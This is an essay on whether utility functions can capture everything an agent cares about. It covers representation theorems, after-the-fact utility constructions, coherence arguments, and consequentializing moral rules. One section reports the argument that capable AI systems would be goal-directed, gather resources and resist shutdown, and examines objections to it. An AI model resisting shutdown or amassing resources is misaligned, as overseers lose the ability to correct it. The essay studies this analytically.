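# Whether a utility function can include everything relevant, and the problem of considerations that do not occur to an agent

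## What a utility function is, and the claim that it leaves nothing out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with what the agent believes and wants. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model buyers and investors, game theorists to represent what each player stands to gain or lose, and philosophers to work out what it means to choose rationally.

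Critics often point to something people care about, such as fairness, a promise, or the regret of having gambled and lost, and object that a utility function leaves it out. Defenders often reply that if the agent cares about it, it can be put in. This reply is hard to refute, and some critics suspect this is because it commits the defender to very little. A separate problem is that people act on the considerations that occur to them at the time, so a feature of an option that would have swayed someone has no effect if it never comes to mind. Judging either issue requires a few formal concepts.

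### Acts, states and outcomes

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a small example that shows all the parts. You find a mushroom. It is probably a paddy straw, which is delicious, but it might be a death cap, which would kill you. Your acts are the options you have to choose between, here eating the mushroom and leaving it. The states are the external circumstances that determine which act leads to which outcome, here the two kinds of mushroom it might be. An outcome is what results from an act, described in as much detail as the decision model allows. Schwarz fills in the numbers like this:

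| | Paddy straw (probability 0.8) | Death cap (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

The probabilities measure how confident you are in each state, and the numbers in the cells are utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Eating comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Not eating comes to −1 whatever the mushroom is. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which here is not eating, even though eating would most likely turn out well. With these utilities, you would have to be more than about 98 percent sure the mushroom was a paddy straw for eating it to be the better choice.

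This depends on what goes into the table's cells. Schwarz illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question you and your partner separately. If both of you confess, each serves five years. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. If both stay silent, each serves one. Suppose you care only about your own sentence. Then confessing is better whatever your partner does, since five years is better than eight and going free is better than serving one. Now suppose you want to minimise the total time the two of you serve. If your partner confesses, the total is ten years if you confess and eight if you stay silent. If your partner stays silent, the totals are eight and two, so silence is better in both cases. The acts and states are the same, but a table that lists only your own sentence no longer describes your problem. Schwarz writes that the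 outcomes "must specify everything that matters to the agent."

Most of the problems discussed below start from that requirement, though it is easy to state and, in the prison example, easy to meet.

### Where the numbers come from

The usual way to give utility numbers a meaning is to start from preferences, which are comparisons, since people don't have such numbers in their heads. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, take preferring A to B to mean, roughly, judging A more desirable or more worthy of choice. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. If there are finitely many options and the preferences are complete and transitive,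 the options form a ranking, and we can number them so that better ones get higher numbers.

Such numbers are an ordinal utility function, which represents only the order of an agent's preferences. If you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk, then 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 0 and −8. The order is enough for choices without risk, but choices with risk involve comparing averages, which depend on the numbers we pick. Steele and Stefánsson compare an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher, although the agent's order of preference among the outcomes is the same.

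This looked like a serious problem in the early twentieth century, when economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order of preference. Frank Ramsey solved it in 1926 by asking about gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. We can measure how much you value Bangkok relative to the other two by offering you a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjusting the chances until you don't mind which you get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the scale. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If they are set at 1 and 5, it gets 4. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius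 and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between the gaps are fixed.

This method works only if the agent's preferences among lotteries are orderly enough. A representation theorem spells out how orderly they have to be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version adds some further axioms to completeness and transitivity:

- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between them is worse.
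- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with A as one of its prizes is at least as good as the same lottery with B in A's place.
- Reduction: two lotteries that give the same prizes with the same overall chances are equally good, however many stages the draw has.

An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks a lottery with higher expected utility above one with lower. Anyone whose preferences are consistent in these ways can therefore be described as maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage proved a similar result in 1954 for cases where the agent is not given the probabilities. In his version, consistent preferences determine both a utility function and a set of probabilities.

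None of the axioms specifies what the agent should care about, and people sometimes choose in ways that seem to break Independence. Even for an agent who satisfies every axiom, the theorem guarantees only that a function with the right shape exists. Schwarz points out that deriving the rule that rational agents should maximise expected utility requires a separate premise, that this function is the agent's "true utility function". Steele and Stefánsson raise the related puzzle that there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and surely not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's own true ends.

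### Money, welfare, and everything the agent cares about

Much of the disagreement over what utility leaves out comes from the word's changing meaning. John Broome's *Utility* (1999) traces its history. In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, and W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. After Jevons, economists came to use a person's "utility" to mean that person's own good, and they later added another meaning.

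The easiest interpretation of utility to rule out is that it is simply money. Daniel Bernoulli recognized in the eighteenth century that the same sum matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and that a sensible person may prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing.

Many economists and philosophers take utility to measure welfare, a reading that Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks has done real damage. By construction, an agent who maximises expected utility is neutral about risks to utility. If utility measures how well someone's life goes, then risk to a person's good is never bad in itself. Suppose the goodness of a day depends only on how many hours you spend thinking about deep problems in philosophy. Then one hour for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble on two hours or none. Broome finds this unattractive, and nothing von Neumann and Morgenstern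 proved requires it. Kenneth Arrow made much the same complaint in 1951. He noted that we could replace their scale with its square and say that people maximise the expected value of the square root of the new numbers. This would describe the same behaviour, only more clumsily, so the original scale has no special claim to measure welfare.

Schwarz takes utility to cover everything that moves the agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror, love and the wish to be a certain kind of person. This reading fits the official definition in economic theory. One of his reasons is that people care about things other than their own good. A mother may knowingly take on hardship for her children, and a soldier may choose a painful death to save comrades. Someone who thinks rationality requires selfishness could call these people irrational, but the supposed fault would lie in their goals.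 If we defined utility as welfare, we would have to say instead that they had failed to act sensibly on their goals, which seems wrong. Another reason is that an agent can't do one act on moral grounds and a different one on emotional grounds at the same time, so the motives somehow have to combine into a single ranking.

The broad reading can also make sense of behaviour that a narrower one cannot. In another of Schwarz's examples, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, and buys the red one more or less arbitrarily. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she declines. If utility depends only on mugs and money, no assignment of utilities fits her behaviour. If the mugs were equally good, she should take the pound, and if the red one were better, she should not have been undecided in the shop. But if Emily cares about giving up something she already owns, then handing over the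 red mug is a different outcome from never having bought it, and her choices are consistent.

On the broad reading, we can no longer infer anything about selfishness, wealth or happiness from "she maximises her utility". We can also infer little about mugs until we know what Emily cares about.

### "We could simply include it"

In July 2018 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, posted *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, which criticised a style of research on idealised agents that starts from the maximisation of expected utility. The writer's example was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Real people use their notions of fairness to decide how to play. Because fairness is one of their values, the utility function is supposed to include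 it already. The writer concluded that human values are partly a matter of how people decide, and that a function on states of the world cannot capture them all.

The first commenter to reply wrote that the difficulty of the game had nothing to do with utility functions, and that if we wanted fairness, "we could simply include it in the utility function". The writer was not persuaded, and answered later in the thread that agents manage to act in such games because they care about something beyond what is "written into their utility function so far".

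In a 2014 online discussion, one participant went further than the commenter, arguing that the utility function includes everything by definition because it takes a state of the world and returns how much you value it. Another participant objected that people also use the term for the value of a particular kind of thing, such as goods. Both were right about usage. But a utility function that someone writes down may still omit something, just as a shopkeeper's written inventory may be missing a crate even if "inventory" is defined as the list of everything in stock.

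The phrase "we could simply include it" also leaves unclear who would include it, and when. It can mean at least three different things, and someone can accept one while doubting the others.

The weakest claim is that some utility function fits an agent's choices once an observer knows those choices. Schwarz accepts a very strong form of this in *Utility*, an earlier version of his chapter on the subject. He holds that no pattern of behaviour can by itself conflict with maximising expected utility, because we can always suppose that the agent had a basic desire to behave in just that way. An after-the-fact utility function is one that someone constructs like this, to fit choices or judgments that are already known.

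The claim that the agent has such a function before choosing is bolder, and how bold depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences as nothing more than choices or dispositions to choose. Completeness is then almost automatic, as Steele and Stefánsson note, because a person facing two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, which leaves open whether the agent has made all the judgments the theory needs. A person may never have judged, for example, whether it is better that two more people in the world learn to read or that two more live to sixty. The theorems require even stranger comparisons. Savage's theorem needs a ranking of every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an "act" that gives you a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Asking people to choose also does not straightforwardly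 reveal a ranking they already had. Schwarz observes that being offered a choice changes what a person believes, so the choice they would make may differ from how they rank the options now.

Schwarz's own account does not support the further claim that the agent can state the function or consult it when deciding. He writes that an agent's utility function represents "their true motives, and all of them", and those motives need not be conscious. The rule of maximising expected utility also does not require anyone to calculate. It specifies which act to choose but not how the agent arrives at it, so habits, instincts and rules of thumb may work perfectly well.

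The claims differ in an ordinary case that Schwarz mentions in passing. You walk to the shop along the highway because it doesn't occur to you that there is a nicer route through the park. An observer who saw only the walk could fit a utility function to it by assuming that you like highways. Schwarz would say that you made a mistake, because the park route was available and was better given what you already believed and wanted. On his description, your utility function already ranked the park above the highway before you set out, so writing that preference into it would not have changed your route.

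## Fitting a utility function to choices already made

Schwarz's claim that no behaviour can conflict with maximising expected utility is surprising, because some choices seem to fit no ranking. In an example from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a guest offered a small, a medium and a large piece of cake takes the medium one. On another occasion, the guest is offered only the small and medium pieces and takes the small one. The first choice suggests that the guest prefers medium to small and the second suggests the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to the pieces fits both.

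The guest has broken the contraction condition, which says that whatever an agent chooses from a larger set, the agent must also choose from any smaller set that still contains it. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, note that if an agent always picks exactly one option, the choices come from a ranking if and only if they satisfy this condition. But the guest hardly seems irrational, because taking the largest piece is rude, and the medium piece is the largest when there are only two. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without looking beyond the choices, for example at the person's aims, values or norms.

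A defender of utility theory can reply that we described the outcomes badly. Taking the medium piece when there is a larger one is different from taking it when there isn't. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, work out what happens if we do this for everything, so that each outcome is a pair consisting of an option and the menu it came from. The guest's choices then fit this utility function:

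| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Small piece, from three | 0 |
| Medium piece, from three | 1 |
| Large piece, from three | 0 |
| Small piece, from two | 1 |
| Medium piece, from two | 0 |

Nothing in this construction depends on cake or manners. The general argument goes like this:

1. An outcome may include anything about the choice, including the other options on the menu.
2. If every outcome includes its whole menu, no outcome ever appears on two different menus.
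3. A utility function may give any number to any outcome.
4. So we can give 1 to whatever the agent chose from each menu and 0 to everything else, and the numbers for one menu will never conflict with the numbers for another.

Whatever the agent chose, it maximised this function. The contraction condition still holds, but only because no menu is ever a subset of another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues remark that violating the condition has become logically impossible.

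The same method works for people who choose for quite different reasons. In an example that Bhattacharyya and colleagues take from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a restaurant customer offered fish or steak orders fish. When the waiter mentions that there are also snails and frog's legs, the customer switches to steak, having inferred that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook steak well. The customer is responding to new information, Sen's guest is following a rule of politeness, and a third person might choose in the same pattern out of absent-mindedness. The method gives all three a table of ones and zeros, and we can't tell from the table which person it describes.

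### From single choices to whole histories

We can extend the construction to everything an agent ever does. An agent's policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible sequence of events. We can treat complete histories as the outcomes, and assign a utility of 1 to each history in which the agent follows the policy at every step and 0 to every other history. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible, and any policy with some chance of departing from it has a lower expected utility.

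If we instead gave a point for each correct step, the agent might score higher by taking one wrong step that prolonged its life and let it collect more points. An agent who tosses a coin to decide is a partial exception. We can make both results equally good, but we can't make tossing strictly better than picking one, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average and can't exceed the utility of its best outcome.

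The construction covers even the standard example of irrational preference. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea, and will always pay a penny to swap a drink for one she likes better. Starting with milk, she pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for milk. She now has the drink she started with and three pennies fewer, and she is willing to repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function on drinks alone can represent her preferences, since tea would have to score higher than itself. A function on drinks and money could fit her trades, but only if it ranked milk with three pennies fewer above milk with all her pennies. A function over histories can fit them by assigning 1 to the histories in which she accepts every such swap. Under this function, she wants to make the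 swaps, so she loses nothing by repeating them.

Treating histories as outcomes is sometimes the right description, even though it sounds like cheating. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but is perfectly happy because they wanted to see Paris. If we refuse to count histories as outcomes, we misdescribe people like this. Whether the woman with the drinks is like the traveller depends on what she wants, which we can't tell from a list of her trades.

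So a utility function that fits the choices always exists, but it has limited use, partly because it is far from unique. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could fix everything but the zero and the unit because they relied on the agent's preferences among all lotteries, including ones nobody will ever offer. A record of behaviour contains only the option chosen from each menu, so we could raise the utility of the chosen options from one to fifty, or rank the rejected ones in any order. We could even give every outcome a utility of zero, so that all of them tie for best and any choice counts as maximising. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) traces this point to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng on inferring goals from behaviour.

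The function also predicts nothing new. If the host brings out a plate with four pieces of cake, the table has no entry for it until the guest has chosen. A guest who consulted the function to decide which piece to take would learn only that the best piece is the one they are going to take. If we knew the guest's whole policy in advance, we could predict every choice without the utility function.

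*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such functions. The paper divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. It measures the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that yields the agent's whole policy must contain at least roughly as much information as the policy. The trivial explanation, that the agent wants to follow this policy, adds only a line or two to a program for the policy, so it is among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. A realistic explanation, with a person's actual wants and typical mistakes, may well be longer.

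### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The trick depends on choosing the outcomes after seeing the choices. If we decide beforehand what counts as the same outcome, an agent can fail the test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' framework specifies, for each option, when choosing it from one menu counts as the same as choosing it from another. If such choices always count as the same, this is the ordinary test, which Sen's guest fails, and if they never do, every agent passes.

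There are useful positions in between. Suppose we describe each piece by its rank on the plate, as the largest, the next-to-largest and so on. The guest took the next-to-largest both times. Under this description, the plate of two (largest and next-to-largest) is part of the plate of three, so the contraction condition applies, and the guest satisfies it. Baccelli and Mongin therefore seem wrong to treat the description as another way of making the condition hold emptily. We can also make a testable prediction. Since the guest ranks next-to-largest above largest, they should not take the largest of four pieces.

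Economists have a more general test of this kind for shopping. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes Sydney Afriat's theorem that purchases at various prices are consistent with maximising utility if and only if they satisfy a condition called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A shopper violates it if, for example, she spends £10 on two apples and four pears in a week when apples cost £1 and pears £2, then spends £10 on four apples and two pears the next week, when the prices are swapped. Each week the other basket would have cost only £8, so she could have bought it and some extra fruit. If she always likes more fruit, no utility function on apples and pears fits her choices. If we count this week's apples and pears as different goods from last week's, the conflict disappears, but any other purchases would pass the test too.

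*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a language model judges violations of seven moral principles as if it had a single ranking of how bad they are. Seven principles make 21 pairs. With two possible verdicts on each pair, there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible sets of verdicts, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking. A model that answered at random would have about one chance in 416 of matching one. The study allows for some noise by requiring the model to agree with the ranking on each pair at least half the time under its looser standard, and at least nine times in ten under its stricter one. But the principles stay the same throughout, so the test could still show that no such ranking exists.

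The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975, in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, that if we may interpret outcomes however we like, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints." No choice could then contradict the theory or count as a mistake under it. People disagree about which distinctions between outcomes are legitimate.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

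The emptiness of after-the-fact utility functions became an issue in AI safety because of a popular argument about very capable AI systems. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Going round the money pump is the standard example. According to the argument, agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced AI systems won't do that, so they will maximise expected utility. Many writers inferred that such systems would be goal-directed, meaning roughly that they would push towards the same results in many different situations, gather resources along the way and resist attempts to shut them down.

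In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to that inference. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces Shah's objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. A robot that only twitches on the floor maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same point with an "agent" that does nothing. Neither is a threat to anyone, so showing that a system maximises expected utility isn't enough to show that it is dangerous.

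Fernandez thought this was sound but left out an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Grace tried to say what that connection might be. Her first complaint was that Shah's argument is about logical implication, but we want to know what AI systems will probably be like. Pressure towards consistency could make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. The title of Shah's post now better fits her reading of the argument as one about logical implication. Replies from the time quote it as "do not imply", while the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists it as "do not entail".

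Grace also objected that an observer can make sense of an agent's behaviour even if the agent is inconsistent inside. She imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could always say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it in fact wants the user to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and it weighs these wants differently from one offer to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace expects the change to be modest. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some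 elaborate sequence of swaps. It would then waste less, so it would probably be better at getting what it already wanted.

This is a good reply, but it requires preferences to be more than a pattern of behaviour. Grace defends that by comparing two parked cars. A couple are happily sitting together in one, and a couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually. Her argument also assumes that AI systems start out with fairly ordinary wants, such as money, points or clicks, which the theorems don't establish. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

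In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step. Thornley argued that the theorems people cite don't show that agents who fail to maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems connect axioms to a utility function, but they aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, put no limits on preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill the gap, but they aren't theorems, and they rest on assumptions that someone could reject.

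Thornley concentrates on completeness because the most careful money pumps for the other axioms, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume it. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't help. If you were indifferent between them, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg, so you have a gap in your preferences instead. Now suppose you start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap gives you something you consider worse than what you gave up, but you end up with a dollar less than you started with.

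Thornley answers that you did not have to make the second swap. You could follow a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you already turned down. You would then keep the album, and no money pump for completeness would work on you. Thornley proves that this policy never makes you act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee both the trades and your own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Petersen (2023) with developing a similar reply into a formal rule for choosing over time.

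Thornley writes that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as maximising expected utility, while Shah's argument requires that every agent can be. They can both be right, because Thornley is talking about preferences and Shah is talking about behaviour. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no assignment of numbers can capture your gap between the egg and the album. But a utility function can still fit your choices. Under Thornley's policy, you would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone if you had earlier given up the egg and a dollar, but you might accept the same swap if you had owned the album all along. A utility function can fit both choices if its outcomes include the history, much as fitting the choices of Sen's guest required outcomes that included the rest of the plate.

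### When a utility function helps to predict behaviour

If we can always find a function that fits, we can ask whether it helps us predict anything. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. For an agent in a maze, a candidate function might give +1 for finding the cheese and −1 otherwise. The paper's method is to work out the most random behaviour that would find the cheese as often as the agent does, then check how well this predicts the agent's moves. If it does no better than assuming that all moves are equally likely, the function doesn't help us predict the agent. An agent that reliably avoids the cheese can score as highly as one that seeks it, since the cheese explains its moves equally well. The function over histories that gives 1 for following the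 agent's policy would get a perfect score for any agent with a fixed policy, so the measure is informative only if we choose the candidate functions before observing the agent.

Some researchers are more sceptical. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that we can at most measure how well a model fits the system it describes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that whether a system has a goal depends on a standard that we must bring from outside, and that the choice of standard is arbitrary. This seems right about choosing the outcomes and the candidate functions. But once we have chosen them, we don't get to decide whether the fitted function correctly predicts new choices.

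*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) includes a test of this sort. The researchers asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religion, animals, countries or policy. They fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average and 88.9 percent in the worst case, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. A table with a separate one or zero for each pair could not have predicted the choices held back, so the fitted utilities do more than record past choices, at least for choices of the same kind. They were a poorer guide in behavioural experiments, where the researchers found a gap between what the models preferred and what motivated them.

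How well an agent's past behaviour predicts its choices in new circumstances is partly a mathematical question. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on what the agent might do in an unfamiliar environment, and no observer can narrow these bounds from behavioural data alone.

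## Moral rules, strict priorities and incomparable goods

Many people believe it is wrong to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing five. This is hard to express as a preference for better outcomes, because one killing seems better than five. A defender of utility theory also has to account for values that no amount of anything else can outweigh, and for values that a person can't rank against each other.

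### Turning a rule into a ranking

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, ranks outcomes by total happiness, so it permits killing whenever that would leave people happier overall. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier described a way to keep the consequentialist structure but reach different verdicts, which philosophers call consequentializing. We count whatever a moral theory treats as important about an act as part of the act's outcome. If it is wrong to break promises, then an outcome in which you have broken one is to that extent bad. An act's outcome, for this purpose, is everything that would be the case if you did it. *Going Algorithmic* quotes a passage in which Dreier points out that having told a lie is a consequence of lying, though not a causal one.

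Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, uses a series of cases to show how much the recipe has to include. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you are on a footbridge beside a large man whose body would stop it. Most people think you may not push him. A consequentializer can agree by ranking one killing as worse than five accidental deaths, and everyone can share this ranking. But if a villain started the trolley, the five deaths would be murders too, and pushing the man still seems wrong.

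Saying that a murder you commit is worse than five that the villain commits causes a problem, because the same rule applies to everyone. Mark Schroeder (2007) shows why in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*. Suppose Franz may not murder even to prevent one murder by Hans and one by Jens. If *f*, *h* and *j* measure how bad a murder by each of them is, we need *f* > *h* + *j*. Hans is under the same rule, so we also need *h* > *f* + *j*. Adding the two inequalities gives *f* + *h* > *f* + *h* + 2*j*, which is possible only if murders by Jens are good.

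The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Franz's ranking puts murders by Franz at the bottom, and Hans's puts murders by Hans there. The review of *Commonsense Consequentialism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the result as a theory on which I minimise the murders I commit, not murders in general.

Even this isn't enough for Muñoz's last case, in which you started the trolley yourself. If you push the man, you will have murdered one person instead of five. To make pushing wrong, your ranking has to treat one killing you do now as worse than several that result from what you did earlier. If the rule also forbids killing now to stop yourself from killing more people later, a fixed ranking leads to the same contradiction between you this morning and you this afternoon as it did between Franz and Hans. The ranking therefore has to be relative to the time as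 well as the agent.

Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that a consequentialist who uses agent-neutral value can consistently accept rules of this kind, so the ranking need not be relative to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes this approach as one on which the outcomes themselves can be relative to the agent, because we distinguish them partly by how they are presented.

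A ranking relative to the agent should not worry a decision theorist, since a utility function always belongs to a particular agent. Making the ranking relative to time is a bigger concession, because you then have one utility function at noon and another at one o'clock, and no single function that you follow all day.

### Why anyone would want to do this

People who believe in rules against killing or lying seem committed to saying that we must sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. Dreier wanted to free ordinary morality from this problem by letting what is good differ from agent to agent, so that these people can say they are maximising the good too. He later argued that a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in different notation, on the grounds that we have no idea of a good outcome independent of what we ought to choose.

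Douglas Portmore defends the project for a different reason. *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be restated in this way. Portmore finds it compelling that bringing about the best outcome is never wrong, but thinks utilitarianism gives the wrong answers in many cases. A restated theory is supposed to keep the compelling idea without the wrong answers. Portmore also replies to the charge that the ranking is rigged. Suppose Abe could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so it makes sense for him to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his, apart from any wish to make a theory give the right answers.

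Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that Dreier and Portmore can't both be right. If the restated theory is the original in different notation, it can't be more plausible than the original.

Mark Schroeder objects that we may not understand the new ranking well enough to find it compelling. What is "good relative to" Franz can't be what is good *for* him, because keeping a promise may leave him much worse off. If the phrase is only a technical term for whatever makes the theory work, Schroeder suggests that we could just as well tell people to bring about what is most "orange relative to" them. That rule would permit and forbid the same acts, but nobody would feel drawn to it. This seems to me a serious problem for Portmore's motive, but it leaves open whether a suitable ranking exists.

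### Brown's three conditions

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, sets out exactly which theories we can restate. In Brown's model, an agent *i* chooses from a finite, non-empty set *A* of possible worlds, each the complete outcome of one available act. A moral theory picks out a set Rᵢ(A), the options in *A* that are right for *i*. Consequentialism is the claim that there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are all and only those at least as good as every alternative. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

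- Agent Neutrality: for any agents *i* and *j* and any set *A*, Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A).
- No Moral Dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if *x* and *y* are both in *A* and both in *B*, and *x* is right and *y* wrong when *i* chooses from *A*, then *y* is also wrong when *i* chooses from *B*.

The harder half of the proof is building the ranking. Option *y* counts as at least as good as *x* if *y* is right when *x* and *y* are the only options. No Moral Dilemmas ensures that this ranking is complete. The proof that it is also transitive starts by supposing that *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*.

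1. In the choice between *x* and *z*, *x* is right and *z* is wrong. By Dominance, *z* is wrong when all three are available.
2. If *y* were right among the three, Dominance would make *z* wrong in the choice between *y* and *z*, but it is right there. So *y* is wrong among the three.
3. If *x* were right among the three, Dominance would make *y* wrong in the choice between *x* and *y*, but it is right there. So *x* is wrong too.
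4. Now every option is wrong, which contradicts No Moral Dilemmas.

A similar argument shows that the right options in any larger set are those highest in this ranking, and Agent Neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

The rule against killing breaks Agent Neutrality. If the options are a world where only I kill someone and a world where only you do, I must choose the second and you must choose the first. A theory with several absolute prohibitions breaks No Moral Dilemmas if someone can be in a position where every option violates one of them.

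Brown's main example of a theory that breaks Dominance is a version of utilitarianism on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent as much well-being as the best alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the threshold drops to 80 and both are right. Sen's polite guest breaks Dominance too, since taking the small piece of cake is wrong when there are three pieces and right when there are two.

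Brown rejects the idea that the good is relative to agents. If a theory fits one such ranking, it fits many, because it never requires us to compare a world from my position with another world from yours. Brown concludes that there is then no single thing, the good, that we all ought to maximise. This is a fair reason not to call the result consequentialism, but it is a weak objection to someone who only wants a utility function for each agent, since those functions need not share a scale.

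We can always get round Dominance by including the menu of options in every outcome, as in the 0-and-1 construction for the cake. But this can't produce a moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong, because on any finite menu at least one option has the highest number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Martin Peterson's proposal of a circular ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option is then wrong because another outranks it. This reproduces the dilemma, but the ranking isn't a utility function, because no assignment of numbers fits a circle. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas aren't plausible anyway. Brown agrees, and thinks it is good for consequentialism that it rules something out.

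### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The natural reason for Abe to keep his promise is that he made it. On the restated theory, the reason is that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that this is backwards, since we think broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them. Christopher Howard (not the Howard who defends agent-neutral value) gives a more recent version of the objection, using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The reason not to kill seems to concern the sixth person, but the restated theory bases it on your preference about your own conduct, which looks like a wish to avoid doing wrong yourself.

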